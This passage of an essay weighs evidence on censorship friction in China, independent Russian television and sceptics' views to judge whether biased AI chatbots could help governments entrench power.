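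Friction can keep people from information without making it impossible to reach. Someone in China who wants to read a blocked website can use a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around the national firewall but takes time and usually money. Surveys found that only about 3–5% of urban residents used one. About as many regular Twitter users posted from mainland China as from Hong Kong, where Twitter was open, even though the mainland had about 100 times as many people online. Among people who knew about VPNs but did not use one, many told researchers they had no reason to, did not know how or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear.

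Most people did not notice the tax either. In a survey of Chinese city dwellers, only half of the internet users knew the firewall existed. People who ran into censorship often got angry, and those who experienced it in Roberts's experiments became less supportive of it. The government therefore has good reason to prefer methods that users could mistake for a slow connection or an uninteresting page.

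Demoting a site in search results creates the same kind of friction, and it is easier for the censor than blocking the site. DuckDuckGo halved the clicks on Russian state sites by moving them down the page, and users showed little sign of missing them. An AI answer that leaves out an argument creates a different kind of friction, because the user can ask a follow-up question in seconds but first has to suspect that something is missing. AI also makes flooding cheaper, since a government no longer needs to pay people to write the posts.

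Censorship that works by making information harder to reach can backfire when it suddenly disrupts people's habits. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China abruptly blocked Instagram, which millions of people used routinely. Hobbs and Roberts describe in *How sudden censorship can increase access to information* how many of these users downloaded VPNs to get Instagram back, then used them to visit Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, which China had blocked long before. A cautious gatekeeper would therefore avoid sudden changes. AI companies already replace their models every few months, and users expect the answers to change a little each time, so a gradual political shift would be hard to notice.

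### Free internet access for Beijing students

Rival chatbots would be a good defence against bias if people left biased sources whenever they had an alternative. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested a version of whether people do this. They randomly gave some of 1,800 university students in Beijing free tools to bypass internet censorship for 18 months, while the rest kept ordinary censored access. During the first four months, some students also received quizzes with small cash prizes and newsletters about foreign news sites.

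Giving students in China free tools to bypass censorship had almost no effect on its own. Nearly half never used the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Encouragement that included prizes had a much larger effect. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, students who received it went from almost no time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times to 5.6 minutes a week, compared with 12.9 minutes for the newspaper's American subscribers on its website. The students kept reading after the prizes ended, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves.

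Reading foreign news also taught the students more about events that China had censored, and led them to trust the government less and expect slower economic growth. Across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile. That is a moderate change for 18 months, and much of it concerns what students said they intended to do. The study is still better evidence of lasting influence than the experiments on biased rankings, which measured opinions within minutes.

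The news did not spread far beyond the people who read it. When a student learned of a sensitive event from foreign news, a roommate's chance of answering a quiz question about it correctly rose by 12.7 percentage points. Suppose 5% of students read foreign news and each has three roommates who don't. Then

$$0.05 \times 3 \times 0.127 \approx 0.019$$

so about another 2% of students learn of the event. Chen and Yang's own model reached a similar conclusion. Censorship would survive if the government's opponents gave many more students free access, but it could break down if they encouraged all of them to read foreign news.

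This weakens the argument that competition between AI companies protects people from a biased one. The students stayed away from blocked websites largely because they underestimated what they were missing, and users of a biased chatbot would probably make the same mistake, even though a second chatbot is easier to open than a blocked website. The comparison is limited because students in Beijing grew up with censored news, while most people in democracies already meet several points of view without looking for them. More encouragingly, a few newsletters and small prizes created a lasting habit in the experiment, so schools or libraries might be able, at little cost, to teach people to compare AI answers.

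### Independent television in Russia

The third premise is that control of information can decide who governs. During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, only one national television channel was independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared election results in places with and without the signal, controlling for other measurable differences.

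The channel reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. The estimates use actual votes and cover whole areas, including residents who never watched the channel. An effect of this size could decide most national elections.

Russian voters in 1999 may have been unusually easy to influence, because the party system was young and the government party was only a few months old. Voters with long-standing loyalties would probably have been swayed less, just as participants in the search experiments were swayed less when they already knew the candidates. The study also measured the effect of adding one dissenting channel to several that supported the government. Losing one outlet would matter far less in a country with many independent ones. A biased chatbot is therefore most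 dangerous where it replaces the last source that disagrees with the government, and less dangerous where it competes with many other sources.

The channel, NTV, lost its independence in 2001, when the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took it over. The government could remove its main television critic because it already controlled a large company and had influence over the courts, not because it had manipulated the news so well. This matters for the fourth premise because control of information helped the government keep other kinds of power it already held, but the case doesn't show anyone gaining those powers through control of information alone.

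### What the sceptics argue

*Misinformation Reloaded?* (Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. People who want false stories can already find more than they could ever read, so making them easier to produce adds little. Most people get their news from mainstream outlets, and tailoring messages to individual readers has usually had small effects. The Beijing experiment also found that demand limits what people read, which supports part of this argument.

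The sceptics' argument applies best to outsiders who have to compete for attention. A gatekeeper supplies the default answer to ordinary questions and can mislead by leaving out true facts, so it doesn't need anyone to go looking for a false story. Studies since 2023 have also weakened the sceptics' case by finding that chatbots are more persuasive than political advertisements, at least among people whom researchers paid to talk to the chatbots.

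In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread because organisations were slow to change how they worked. They expect people to remain in control of AI and see most catastrophic scenarios as speculative. But they take gradual political harms seriously, including concentrated power and a weaker free press. They also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because that would increase everyone's dependence on those companies.

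Slow adoption is a poor objection to the argument that AI could entrench political power through control of information. Google added AI Overviews to a page that people already used, and so reached billions of them in little more than a year. Steering information also doesn't require advanced AI, as Yandex's news headlines showed. Slow adoption is a good objection to versions of the argument that depend on AI soon replacing soldiers and officials.

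Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on institutions is harder to answer. Courts, newspapers, rival companies and elections would all have to fail before a biased chatbot could keep anyone in power. Supporters of the entrenchment argument can reply that these institutions depend on information too. Voters can't punish a bias they haven't heard of, and a newspaper that has lost its readers to AI answers may not have the staff to uncover it. Institutions can also be slow. European regulators and courts took almost 14 years to settle the dispute about Google's shopping results, which is long enough for several elections.

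### Ordinary harms and catastrophic ones

Most of the harm gatekeepers have done so far falls well short of entrenching political power. The outcomes below differ mainly in whether people can later correct them.

| Outcome | How people could reverse it |
|---|---|
| A news site loses half its visitors from search | Regulation, payment or other sources of readers, if they come before the site closes |
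| A chatbot gives a slanted answer | Other sources, a correction or a different chatbot |
| A hidden bias decides one election | The next election, or the courts if someone finds evidence in time |
| A government uses AI answers to hide its critics and keeps winning | Foreign or underground news, or a split among the rulers |
| A government no longer needs its citizens' work, taxes or obedience | Possibly nothing |

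Only the last two are entrenchment, and only the last is the permanent loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues call an existential catastrophe. They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer have much say, from absolute disempowerment, in which people may struggle to meet basic needs. People who are only relatively disempowered might not see much wrong, because crime could be low, public services could be good, and elections could continue while AI systems did most of the governing.

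Lost traffic is a commercial problem for one newspaper, but if it forced most of a country's newspapers to close, the government would find it easier to use AI answers to hide its critics. The number of independent newsrooms that can still afford to investigate a government or an AI company is therefore a better early warning of this danger than the political bias of any single chatbot.
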